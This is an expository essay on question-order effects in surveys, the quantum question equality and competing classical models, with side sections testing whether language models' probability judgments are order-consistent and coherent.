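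In the Hall of Fame poll, the interviewers mentioned the charges that Rose had gambled on baseball before asking about him, and the charges that Jackson had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series before asking about him. Respondents had therefore heard about one scandal when they answered the first question and two when they answered the second. A person with a stable way of judging such cases could reasonably have answered a question differently depending on whether it came first or second.

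Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, show that a model using only ordinary probability theory cannot produce an order effect if answering leaves the respondent's state of mind unchanged. If answering can change that state, such a model can reproduce essentially any data from a sequence of questions, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

### Hearing a question and answering it

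In the Gallup poll, everyone who heard the first question was also asked to answer it, so the poll can't show whether hearing it or answering it made the difference. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, kept two items in the same order and varied only whether people responded to the first. They wanted a more direct sign of construction than an order effect, which could also arise if people hold stable information and give more weight to whatever comes first or last.

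They showed students pairs of made-up advertisements, one with a pleasant picture and one with an unpleasant picture. The students rated how the second advertisement made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). In half of the trials they had also rated the first advertisement, and in the other half they had only looked at it. These are the average ratings of the second advertisement from an experiment with 20 students:

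| Order of pictures | First one only seen | First one also rated |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, then unpleasant | 4.36 | 3.81 |
| Unpleasant, then pleasant | 5.60 | 6.63 |

Rating the first picture made an unpleasant second picture seem worse and a pleasant one seem better. In an experiment with 50 students, the second advertisement combined both pictures, and the differences were in the same directions but smaller, at about 0.3 points. A third experiment, with different pictures, repeated the main result.

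The order of the pictures can't explain these differences, because it was the same in both columns. Rating a picture may have changed the students' feelings, as White and colleagues propose, but it may also have made them look at the picture more carefully. The first rating may also have served as a reference point for the second. White and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two ratings, but their samples were small. The students were also seeing these advertisements for the first time, so they had no existing attitude to report. People might be much less affected by rating a politician they had followed for years.

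Researchers can separate hearing from answering more cleanly in a language model by writing the first answer into the transcript themselves, as Armstrong did.

### Invented data and the martingale test

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and assigns one probability to any given text. An interview that asks about Clinton first and one that asks about Gore first are different texts, and nothing in the model's design makes their probabilities match. Some newer models can fill in the words of a text in any order, which allows a stricter comparison using a single text. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that one of them, LLaDA-2.1-mini, assigned the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which it filled in the words. These probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 1.6 per token, so the model's predictions could not all have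 come from one joint distribution.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability in older models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Suppose a model has been given the results of 50 coin tosses and assigns heads a 60 percent chance on the next one. It then generates a toss itself, adds it to the text, and predicts again. If it assigns heads a 62 percent chance after generating heads, it should assign 57 percent after generating tails, because 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 57 = 60. The generated toss contains no information about the coin, so on average it should not change the prediction. This requirement is called the *martingale property*, and every exchangeable series has it.

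The same arithmetic applies to the Gallup poll. If answers were fixed and earlier questions did not disturb them, Gore's "yes" share would be the same whether his question came first or after the Clinton question, combining respondents who gave either answer about Clinton. In the table, his share is 76.2 percent when his question came first and 66.7 percent when it followed Clinton's.

Falck and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but used GPT-4 in only some of the experiments. They compared each model with an ideal forecaster that starts with a prior belief and updates it by the rules of probability. Given 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range when generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left that range more often when generating 100. With random numbers from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the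 main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

The long runs are weaker evidence than the short ones because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short runs. The failures in those runs still show that what a model had just invented could change its later predictions on average, as if it had learned something.

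Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much it matters. They showed two Qwen2.5 models 256 zeros and ones and scored their predictions of the next symbol, after a small adjustment that kept any probability from being zero. The smaller model's predictions were 0.020 bits worse than an ideal forecaster's, and the larger model's were 0.011 bits worse, where recording a fair coin toss takes 1 bit. Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples does at least as well, on average, as using a single order, much as averaging many survey questions reduces error. Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the text.

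They recommend averaging over orders only where the order is irrelevant to the task. In a conversation about values, an earlier answer may be a good reason for a later one, and averaging would hide that.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A model can also be inconsistent when its answers can't influence one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, using a separate prompt for each question. One pair was whether a random day in England would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as:

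P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

The results followed a pattern also seen in experiments with people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero, while sums with more plus terms came out too high. The larger models in each family were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

Incoherent reports can come from coherent judgments. In the theory that Zhu and Griffiths favor, a person or model has a coherent underlying probability but estimates it from a few samples and pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. With eight samples and a mild pull, an underlying probability θ is reported as 0.8θ + 0.1 on average. If the three underlying probabilities in the example are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the reports average 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. A model that answered 50 percent to every question would also produce the pattern, so the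 pattern alone can't show whether the model had an underlying judgment.

Wording can also distort such tests. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a trained classifier to pairs of statements to estimate how likely a model considered one statement given the other. Reordering a pair from "x and P" to "P and x" changed the estimates, much more in some models and subjects than in others. The researchers caution that the change may reflect the wording rather than the model's beliefs.

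Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the effects of wording from lasting inconsistency in seven current models. The models read short records, such as an inspection log for a machine with one of three possible faults. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of each hidden cause *z*, and the probability of X given each cause. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal the combination of the others:

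P(X) = Σ P(*z*) × P(X | *z*)

The two sides differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Near 50 percent, that is about 6 points. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly centered on zero, while Gemini's centered on nonzero values. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

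All seven models were nearly consistent on simple problems whose records stated every number. The largest gaps appeared when the records used words such as "usually" and the outcome depended on several linked claims. Within each model, answers tended to be less accurate where the gaps were larger, so inconsistency can be a useful sign of error even when nobody knows the right answer.

The consistent models may not have stored the probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning for each answer, so they may have calculated each probability afresh, as one would calculate 17 times 24. No comparable calculation would make separately constructed answers agree on whether Clinton is honest or whether a city should expand affirmative action.

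## The quantum question equality

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both question orders. Wang and Busemeyer's model of how people answer questions requires this share to be the same, however much the order changes the other results. The model uses quantum probability theory, which physicists developed for measurements whose results depend on the order in which they are made.

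The model uses only the mathematics of quantum theory. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, set aside whether the brain is a quantum computer. Tull and Ozawa add that this kind of description could emerge from an ordinary system such as a neural network.

### Belief as a direction

Ordinary probability theory treats the people who would say yes to a question as a set. Those who would say yes to two questions are the overlap of two sets, and the overlap is the same whichever set comes first. Quantum probability theory replaces the sets with directions in space, using four rules:

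1. A person's belief is a vector, an arrow of length 1 in a space that can have many dimensions.
2. Each answer is a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the arrow's starting point. The subspaces for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles.
3. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the vector's projection onto that answer's subspace. The projection is like the shadow of the arrow under a light shining straight down on the subspace.
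4. Once the person has answered, their belief vector becomes that projection, stretched back to length 1. Mathematicians call this the normalized projection.

Pythagoras's theorem ensures that the squared lengths of the "yes" and "no" projections add up to 1, as probabilities must. The fourth rule causes order effects, because the person's vector has changed by the time they reach the second question.

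Wang and Busemeyer illustrate the rules with invented numbers in two dimensions, where each answer is a line. If "yes" for Clinton is drawn as a horizontal line, "no" is a vertical one. The "yes" line for Gore is at 45 degrees to Clinton's, and his "no" line is perpendicular to his "yes" line. The person's belief vector lies between the two "yes" lines, about 33 degrees from Clinton's and 12 degrees from Gore's. Its projection onto Clinton's "yes" line has length 0.8367, so the probability of "yes" is 0.8367², or 0.70. For Gore, the probability is 0.9789², or 0.96.

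If the Clinton question comes first, a "yes" moves the person's vector to the horizontal line and a "no" moves it to the vertical line. Both lines are 45 degrees from each of Gore's lines, so the person is then equally likely to say yes or no about Gore. The probability of "yes" for Gore drops from 0.96 when his question comes first to 0.50 when it comes second. The same reasoning gives 0.50 for Clinton when his question comes second. Gore's 26-point lead in first answers therefore disappears in second answers, which is an extreme version of what happened in the Gallup poll.

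| Pair of answers in the example | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 35% | 48% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 35% | 2% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 15% | 48% |
| No to both | 15% | 2% |

Every row changes with the order of the questions, but the two answers differ exactly half of the time either way. In two dimensions, this is because after any answer to the first question, the chance of the opposite answer to the second depends only on the angle between the two "yes" lines, which is the same in both orders.

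In the Gallup poll, 8 percent of people who said yes about Clinton then said no about Gore, while 38 percent of those who said no about Clinton then said yes about Gore. The two-dimensional model requires these figures to be equal. Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II*, tested an equivalent condition and found that both the Clinton–Gore and the Rose–Jackson polls strongly violate it. To describe such polls, the model needs more dimensions, which let the chance of a differing answer depend on the first answer.

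### Why the answers differ equally often

The equality holds in any number of dimensions, and the proof is short. Let *A* be the operation that projects a vector onto "yes" to the first question, and *B* the same for the second. Projecting onto "no" is 1 − *A* for the first question and 1 − *B* for the second, where 1 leaves the vector unchanged. Projecting again onto the same subspace changes nothing, so *AA* = *A*.

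For a belief vector *S*, the probability of "yes" to A and then "no" to B is the squared length of (1 − *B*)*AS*. A standard property of projections turns this into ⟨*S*, *A*(1 − *B*)*A* *S*⟩, where the angle brackets mean the inner product, a way of multiplying two vectors to get a number. The operator for "yes, then no" is therefore *A*(1 − *B*)*A*, and the one for "no, then yes" is (1 − *A*)*B*(1 − *A*). Adding them gives the operator for "the answers differ":

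*A*(1 − *B*)*A* + (1 − *A*)*B*(1 − *A*)
= (*A* − *ABA*) + (*B* − *AB* − *BA* + *ABA*)
= *A* + *B* − *AB* − *BA*

Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the last line unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

This is the quantum question (QQ) equality. Researchers write *q* for the left side minus the right side, so the model predicts *q* = 0. The term *ABA*, the probability of "yes" to both questions when A comes first, generally changes with the question order, but it cancels out of the sum.

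Most quantum models of judgment have angles that researchers choose to fit the data. The equality has no angles to fit, because it holds for every belief vector and every pair of yes-or-no questions. Kang proves that it also holds on average across survey respondents with different vectors and subspaces, as long as question order is assigned at random. The equality gives zero for each person, so the average is also zero. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* adds that the result is very unlikely to extend to more than two questions, or to questions with more than two answers.

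Fixed, undisturbed answers also satisfy the equality, because they make every row of the joint table match across question orders, including the two mixed rows whose combined share the equality compares. Tull and Ozawa therefore describe it as a partial absence of an order effect, which is not by itself evidence of anything quantum. The equality is a demanding condition only when question order clearly affects the answers.

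### One formula for Moore's four types

The model can produce all four of the order effects that Moore identified. The change in A's "yes" probability when it comes second instead of first is

2 × [P(B yes, then A yes) − *h* √(P(A) P(B))]

Here P(A) and P(B) are the "yes" probabilities when each question comes first. The index *h*, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the belief vector's projections onto the two "yes" answers align. In the two-dimensional example, *h* is the cosine of 45 degrees, about 0.71. The formula for B starts with P(A yes, then B yes) and uses the same *h*. A large enough *h* makes both "yes" probabilities fall, a small enough *h* makes both rise, and values in between can raise one and lower the other.

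Requiring both formulas to share one *h* is equivalent to the QQ equality. Wang and Busemeyer calculate *h* from the Clinton–Gore poll and get 0.840 using the change in Clinton's share and 0.842 using the change in Gore's. Because they have to estimate *h* from the answers they want to explain, they can't use the model to predict which of the four effects a new pair of questions will show, only that *q* will be zero.

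### Six sets of answers

For the Clinton–Gore table, *q* is (4.47 + 17.67) − (19.91 + 2.55) = −0.32 percentage points, or about −0.003.

To judge whether a value of *q* is larger than chance would produce, Wang and Busemeyer use a standard test for comparing two shares. Combining both groups, 196 of 879 people gave different answers, a share *p* of 0.223. The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between the groups:

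√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/447 + 1/432)) = 0.028

Dividing *q* by this gives a *z* of −0.11. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would count against the equality at the usual 5 percent level.

Their second test fits the joint tables twice, once freely and once with the equality imposed, and measures how much worse the second fit is. The resulting chi-square statistic has one degree of freedom, and values above 3.84 count against the equality. For Clinton and Gore it is 0.012. With samples this large, the statistic is almost exactly the square of *z*, so the second test adds little to the first. The same poll failed the comparison of all four rows, which fixed answers must pass, with a statistic of 10.1 against a threshold of 7.8.

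Wang and Busemeyer applied both tests to the four Gallup polls in Moore's review and to two laboratory experiments of their own. In the experiments, they repeated the questions about racial hostility and asked about affirmative action programs for racial minorities and for women.

| Questions | People in each order | Gave different answers | *q* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 447 and 432 | 22.1% and 22.5% | −0.003 | −0.11 |
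| Gingrich and Dole | 437 and 377 | 40.3% and 40.6% | −0.003 | −0.09 |
| Racial hostility (Gallup) | 459 and 486 | 17.9% and 19.8% | −0.019 | −0.74 |
| Rose and Jackson | 506 and 462 | 34.2% and 19.0% | 0.151 | 5.30 |
| Racial hostility (laboratory) | 116 and 108 | 35.3% and 27.8% | 0.076 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action (laboratory) | 118 and 106 | 20.3% and 16.0% | 0.043 | 0.83 |

Five of the six pass, but some passes are stronger evidence than others. The margin of error on *q* is about 5 points in the larger polls and 10 to 12 points in the laboratory experiments, which could easily have missed a real violation. Wang and Busemeyer call the prediction for affirmative action "highly accurate", but that overstates the result, given a difference of 4 points in such a small sample. The order effects for affirmative action and for Gingrich and Dole are also small enough to be chance. Comparing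 all four rows gives chi-squares of 1.7 and 4.4, both below the threshold of 7.8, so the results are also consistent with fixed answers that the questioning did not disturb. The best evidence comes from Clinton–Gore and Gallup's racial hostility poll, where question order clearly affected the answers and *q* still stayed within 2 points of zero.

### Seventy national surveys

Wang, Solloway and colleagues then ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), analyzing 70 national surveys in the United States, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. The Pew Research Center conducted 66 of the surveys between 2001 and 2011, and Gallup conducted the other four, according to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014).

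Busemeyer and Wang plot each of 70 surveys as a point. The horizontal axis shows the change in the share answering yes to A and no to B when the question order is reversed, and the vertical axis shows the change in the share answering no to A and yes to B. If the equality held exactly, the two changes would be equal and opposite, and every point would lie on a line through zero with a slope of −1. The points lie close to that line, and the correlation between the two changes is −0.82.

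A perfect match would give a correlation of −1. Some of the shortfall must be sampling error, since a survey of 1,000 people can easily miss the true *q* by a few points. A correlation also can't show that the slope is −1 or that the line passes through zero, so the position of the points matters as much as the coefficient. A summary of the research grant on Grantome describes the order effects in these surveys as large and significant, so the surveys didn't pass the test merely because question order made no difference.

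The regularity may extend beyond yes-or-no answers. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2018) describes an experiment by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood during the 2016 US presidential primaries. People estimated a candidate's chance of winning the nomination if the candidate had won, or lost, two particular state primaries. The estimates depended on which primary came first, but the estimate after two wins and the estimate after two losses had the same sum, on average, in both orders. This is the equivalent of the QQ equality for estimates.

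Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, cite recent data in which readers' responses to literature violate the equality, and conclude that projections cannot describe those responses. The 70 surveys therefore support the equality as a regularity in American opinion polls, but it may not hold for every kind of judgment.

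### Rose, Jackson and the background information

The Hall of Fame poll violates the equality by a wide margin. Respondents said "yes" to one player and "no" to the other 34 percent of the time when Pete Rose came first, and 19 percent when Shoeless Joe Jackson did. When the equality holds, any rise in "yes" to both comes with an equal fall in "no" to both. In this poll, both rose when Jackson came first, "yes" to both from 34 to 42 percent and "no" to both from 32 to 39 percent. The two formulas for order effects also require different values of *h*, about 0.84 for Rose and 0.71 for Jackson.

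Wang and Busemeyer say that the model should fail here because the poll broke a condition of the equality, which is that only answering the first question changes a person's state of mind before the second. The interviewer's description of the charges against the second player could also change it. Aerts and colleagues model this by having each description rotate the belief vector before the question projects it. The operators for the two orders then don't match, and *q* can in principle take any value from −1 to 1.

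This explains the failure, but a model that allows any value of *q* makes no prediction about surveys with background information. The line between background and question is also unclear. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) points out that one could treat each description as part of the question that follows it. The poll would then contain two long questions with nothing in between, and the equality should nearly hold. Every question contains some information, if only a name, so researchers need to decide what counts as background before they see the answers, or they could explain away any failure of the equality.

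Inside Science reports that, as Wang and her colleagues had predicted, the equality held when the two questions came back to back but not in a survey that placed a third question between them.

### A definite state without a definite answer

In the projective model, each respondent brings a belief vector to the interview instead of a fixed answer to each question. The vector is fully definite, but it usually gives each answer only a probability. The person in the example has a 70 percent chance of saying "yes" about Clinton. That figure does not reflect the researcher's uncertainty about a hidden answer, because the person has no answer until they respond.

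If a vector lies in an answer's subspace, that answer is certain. But in the two-dimensional example, a person who is certain about Clinton has an even chance of saying yes or no about Gore, so nobody can be certain about both. Psychologists who use the model call such questions *incompatible*. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* describes a person having to shift from one pair of axes to another to move from one question to the other. A familiar pair of questions may share one set of axes. Then *AB* = *BA*, the order has no effect, and the person can be certain about both.

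In the projective model, something stable exists before the question and shapes the answer, but the evaluation that a survey records forms during questioning. Wang and Busemeyer favor this view, but the equality alone can't establish it, because some models with fixed private opinions also satisfy the equality.

Busemeyer and Wang offer another kind of evidence from an experiment in which people saw pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When participants only had to decide, the probability of attacking was 69 percent. In another condition, they first classified each face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy". They called 17 percent of the faces good and attacked 41 percent of those, and they attacked 63 percent of the faces they called bad. Overall, the probability of attacking was 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 59 percent. If people had already classified each face silently,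 reporting the classification should not have lowered the probability by 10 points.

In the quantum account, people who only had to decide could leave the category unresolved. A simpler possibility is that labeling a face changed how people thought about it. Tull and Ozawa reproduce the results with ordinary probabilities by letting the first answer change a person's state. They also note that the simplest quantum model can fit the data from these faces but not from a set of wide faces.

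The model makes a riskier prediction about repeated questions. Someone who says yes about Clinton and is immediately asked again should certainly repeat the answer, because their vector already lies on the "yes" line. If the Gore question comes in between, it moves the vector off that line, and in the two-dimensional example the second answer about Clinton is equally likely to be yes or no. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues that had previously shown order effects. They report that an intervening question made the original answer uncertain again.

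But *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) notes that some people repeat their first answer when asked a question again. Projections can't describe a person who does this reliably and also shows order effects. For the first answer to always stay the same after another question, the two questions' projections must satisfy *AB* = *BA*, which rules out an order effect. Aerts and colleagues think the model lacks memory. People who have formed an opinion don't need to form it again, but after the question about Gore changes the belief vector, the vector keeps no separate record of the answer about Clinton.

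## Why passing the equality does not identify the mechanism

The opinion polls can seem to prove that people construct their attitudes while answering. The argument would run like this:

1. Question order changes people's answers, yet the two answers differ equally often in both orders.
2. The projective model requires exactly this, so people must answer by projection.
3. Projection produces an answer that did not exist before the question.
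4. People therefore construct the attitudes they report.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a review, treats the equality as "a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure". A clear failure would count against the projective model, but a pass supports it only to the extent that other explanations predict a failure. *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015) points out that a quantum model has to obey the equality, but data that obey it may still not fit the standard quantum formalism. Several mechanisms that use no quantum mathematics also pass, including some in which everyone has a stored attitude from the start.

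### Repeating the first answer

Suppose 80 percent of people say yes to question A when it comes first, and 40 percent say yes to question B when it comes first. A random half of respondents repeat their first answer when they reach the second question, and the rest answer it as they would have if it had come first. In second position, B then gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent yes, and A gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 percent yes, so A's 40-point lead disappears.

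If opinions on A and B are unrelated, the joint answer distributions are:

| Pair of answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 56% | 36% |
| Yes to A, no to B | 24% | 24% |
| No to A, yes to B | 4% | 4% |
| No to both | 16% | 36% |

The answers differ 28 percent of the time in both orders, so *q* = 0. Kang calls this mechanism symmetric repetition and proves that it satisfies the equality for any "yes" rates and any rate of repetition. People who repeat their first answer never give two different answers, and everyone else gives different answers equally often in both orders. The same reasoning applies if opinions on A and B are correlated.

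The two-dimensional projective model can't produce this table, because under that model the chance of switching to the opposite answer is the same after every first answer. In the table, that chance is 30 percent after a "yes" to A, 20 percent after a "no" to A, 10 percent after a "yes" to B and 40 percent after a "no" to B.

The table also doesn't show whether anyone has a stored attitude. Every respondent could have a fixed opinion on both questions, and half of them could be hiding their opinion on the second to seem consistent. Alternatively, respondents may have no opinions at all, and each new answer could come from the toss of a weighted coin. The percentages would be the same in both cases. A language model could repeat itself in the same way.

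### Contradicting the first answer

Repetition pulls the two "yes" rates toward each other, so it doesn't explain polls in which both rise. In Gallup's racial hostility poll, more people attributed widespread dislike to each group when the question about that group came second. If about 11 percent of respondents said no to whichever question came first and then yes to the other, reversing the order would raise the share giving one mixed pair of answers by 11 points and lower the share giving the other by 11. The actual changes were a 12-point rise and a 10-point fall. These respondents could have firmly believed that dislike was rare in both groups but felt uncomfortable saying so twice.

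Tull and Ozawa describe a model that combines both habits. Each person starts with stored answers to both questions and belongs to one of three types. When people of the first type answer one question, their stored answer to the other stays the same. For the second type, it becomes a copy of the answer they just gave, and for the third type, it becomes the opposite. Only people's types and starting answers are random. The model fits the Clinton–Gore poll with an error of 0.75 percent.

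A mix of people who copy their first answer, people who reverse it, and people who report stored answers also satisfies the equality exactly. Copiers never give two different answers, reversers always do, and the rest do only if their stored answers differ. The share of people who give two different answers is therefore the same whichever question comes first, as the equality requires.

### Switching, mixing and priming

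Kang looks more generally at mechanisms in which the chance of switching doesn't depend on how popular the answers are. Let *u* and *v* be the "yes" rates for A and B when each comes first. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of switching after "yes" and after "no" when A comes first, and *c* and *d* the same chances when B comes first. Then

*q* = *u*(*a* − *b*) − *v*(*c* − *d*) + (*b* − *d*)

If *u* and *v* vary freely from topic to topic, *q* stays at zero only when all four chances are equal. The two-dimensional projective model meets this condition when the angle between the questions is fixed. A respondent who rolls a die and switches whenever it lands on six also meets it. Symmetric repetition satisfies the equality in a different way, because its switching rates change with the popularity of the answers.

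A poll can also pass when its respondents use different mechanisms. Kang's result about averaging over respondents applies to any mechanisms that satisfy the equality, so some respondents could have fixed answers, some could repeat themselves and some could answer by projection. The poll could even pass if no respondent satisfied the equality, because *q* = 0.1 in one group would cancel *q* = −0.1 in another group of the same size.

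Memory could also explain the equality. Costello and Watts (2017) assume in *Mathematical invariants in people’s probabilistic reasoning* that people judge how likely something is by recalling examples and counting them, with occasional mistakes. Examples just used for one question are easier to recall for the next. In their derivation, a "yes" to one question raises the chance of "yes" to a related question, and a "no" raises the chance of "no" by the same amount. If that amount is 5 points and the "yes" rates are again 80 and 40 percent, the two answers differ 51 percent of the time in either order.

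This account does not easily fit the Clinton–Gore poll. If everyone has the same probabilities and both "yes" rates start above half, the formula moves both rates in the same direction, but Clinton's rose and Gore's fell. The account fits another set of results better. People's probability estimates for "A and B" and "A but not B" should add up to their estimate for A. In one experiment, the sum was too high by 0.26 on average, and the corresponding sum for B was too high by 0.23. Yet P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should be zero, averaged 0.01. Random counting errors would produce this pattern. Costello and Watts show that the quantum model does not predict it, because in that model an error in either of the first two sums requires an equally large error in the last expression.

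### How the quantum modelers reply

Wang and colleagues considered repetition before Kang did. If people repeat their first answers at a constant rate, the shift in B equals that rate times the difference between the two initial "yes" rates. In the example above, the shift is 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. Order effects should therefore be larger for pairs of questions whose "yes" rates differ more. According to Kang, the human data gave a correlation of only 0.04 between the predicted and observed patterns.

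The survey results also count against simple repetition, which would leave each mixed pair of answers at the same percentage in both orders, as in the table above. In the 70 national surveys, the two mixed pairs tended to change in opposite directions, much more consistently than sampling error alone would usually produce.

The quantum modelers can also argue that their model had to satisfy the equality, while many of its rivals satisfy it only if their parameters happen to match. For example, Wang and colleagues examined a model in which people start from their first answer and adjust it. It satisfies the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both orders, which nothing in the model requires. This argument is a good reason to take the projective model seriously, but symmetric repetition and the three-type model also give *q* = 0 without any fitting.

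Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, responded to Wang and colleagues' challenge to find a suitable model based on ordinary probability. They describe a class of repeat-choice models that predict the equality, or make it very likely, and account for the survey data about as well as the quantum model. They also object to testing such models on pooled data as if all respondents were alike, because doing so can lead researchers to reject a correct model.

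A population with two equal groups shows how that can happen. In the first group, 80 percent say yes to A when it comes first, and 40 percent say yes to B when it comes first. Half of this group repeat their first answer on the second question. In the second group, the rates are 20 percent for A and 60 percent for B, and nobody repeats. Overall, 50 percent say yes to either question when it comes first, so a model that treats everyone alike predicts no order effect. But when the questions come second, the share saying yes falls to 40 percent for A and rises to 60 percent for B. The correlation of 0.04 is strong evidence against a single rate of repetition in a uniform population, but much weaker evidence against repetition in general.

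### Difficulties within the quantum account

The projective model also has trouble with data other than *q*. The Clinton–Gore poll rules out its simplest, two-dimensional version, and adding dimensions makes the model more flexible.

*Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2018) tested the equations that follow from the simplest version of the quantum model, along with predictions that apply in any number of dimensions. The tests built on a well-known experiment about Linda, a fictional former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Quantum models explain this judgment by assuming that people first consider whether Linda is a feminist and then whether she is a bank teller.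 This explanation works only if the order of the two questions matters.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore asked people the two questions directly, in both orders. The experiments used Linda and three other characters, on paper and on computer, with and without payment. The results contradicted the quantum models' predictions. This failure concerns one application of the models and leaves the equality's success in opinion polls intact, but it weakens the case for treating projection as a general account of how people judge.

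A more basic difficulty is that the projective model cannot account for order effects and reliably repeated answers together, as *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) showed.

Let *A* and *B* be the projections onto "yes" to each question, as before. After "yes" to A and then "yes" to B, a belief vector that started as *S* points in the direction of *BAS*. If the person is certain to say yes to A again, projecting onto *A* once more must change nothing. If this holds for every *S*, then *ABA* = *BA*. An equation between products of projections stays true when the order of the factors on both sides is reversed, so *ABA* = *AB*. Therefore *AB* = *BA*, and the order of the questions has no effect.

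How serious this problem is depends on how reliably people repeat their answers. Busemeyer and Wang's experiment with 325 people suggested that an intervening question makes the original answer uncertain, but Fuyama and colleagues note that only one experiment has tested this and that its interpretation is disputed. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* proposes a compromise in which some people reconsider the repeated question and others copy their earlier answer from memory, perhaps to save effort. The first two answers still follow the original model exactly, so the equality holds whether or not people answer from memory, and it can't distinguish between the two versions of the model.

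In *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019) proposed a different fix for the projective model. That model uses the same projection to set the probability of an answer and to change the person's state afterward. A *quantum instrument* specifies the two separately. In their model, the projections for the two questions satisfy *AB* = *BA*, but answering one question can still change the person's answer to the other, so the model allows both order effects and reliable repetition of answers. Tull and Ozawa's three-type model is a later version of the same idea without quantum terms.

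More general quantum models can also violate the equality. In some of them, an answer reflects the person's state only imperfectly. In Kang's numerical trials of such models, *q* stayed at zero when the imperfection was symmetric, but not in some asymmetric versions. A failed test therefore rejects the projective model, but not quantum models of judgment as a whole.

### From projection to construction

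Even if people do answer by projection, it doesn't follow that they construct all their attitudes. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues explain that someone whose belief vector already lies along an answer just reports that answer, and the vector stays the same. On a given question, most of a population could be such people, with only a minority undecided, and *q* would still be zero.

Ozawa and Khrennikov's repair makes it even harder to infer construction from the equality. Because *AB* = *BA* in their approach, a person can have consistent probabilities for every combination of answers before the interview starts. The order effect comes entirely from the disturbance that answering causes. Fuyama and colleagues say such a model "recovers mental realism", the view that a question reveals something already in the mind. So two quantum models can both satisfy the equality but differ on whether the answer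 existed beforehand.

Tull and Ozawa show that a model using ordinary probability and just three mental states, blank, "yes" and "no", can fit any results from two yes-or-no questions asked in both orders. Everyone starts blank. The first question moves them to "yes" or "no" with some probability, and that state sets the probabilities for the second answer. The Clinton–Gore poll therefore fits this model, in which nobody has a stored answer, as well as a model in which everybody has stored answers to both questions.

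Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026), in *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, explain why order effects don't show whether judgments have definite values before anyone asks for them. They discuss judgments that people make about their own thinking, such as how confident they are in a decision. A simple account assumes that each judgment already has a definite value and that asking for one doesn't change the others. If so, average confidence, for example, should be the same whether people have just rated their chance of error or their feeling of knowing the answer. If it differs, at least one assumption is false, but the difference doesn't show which. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez find it more natural to conclude that asking for one judgment disturbs the others, which is compatible with definite values beforehand.

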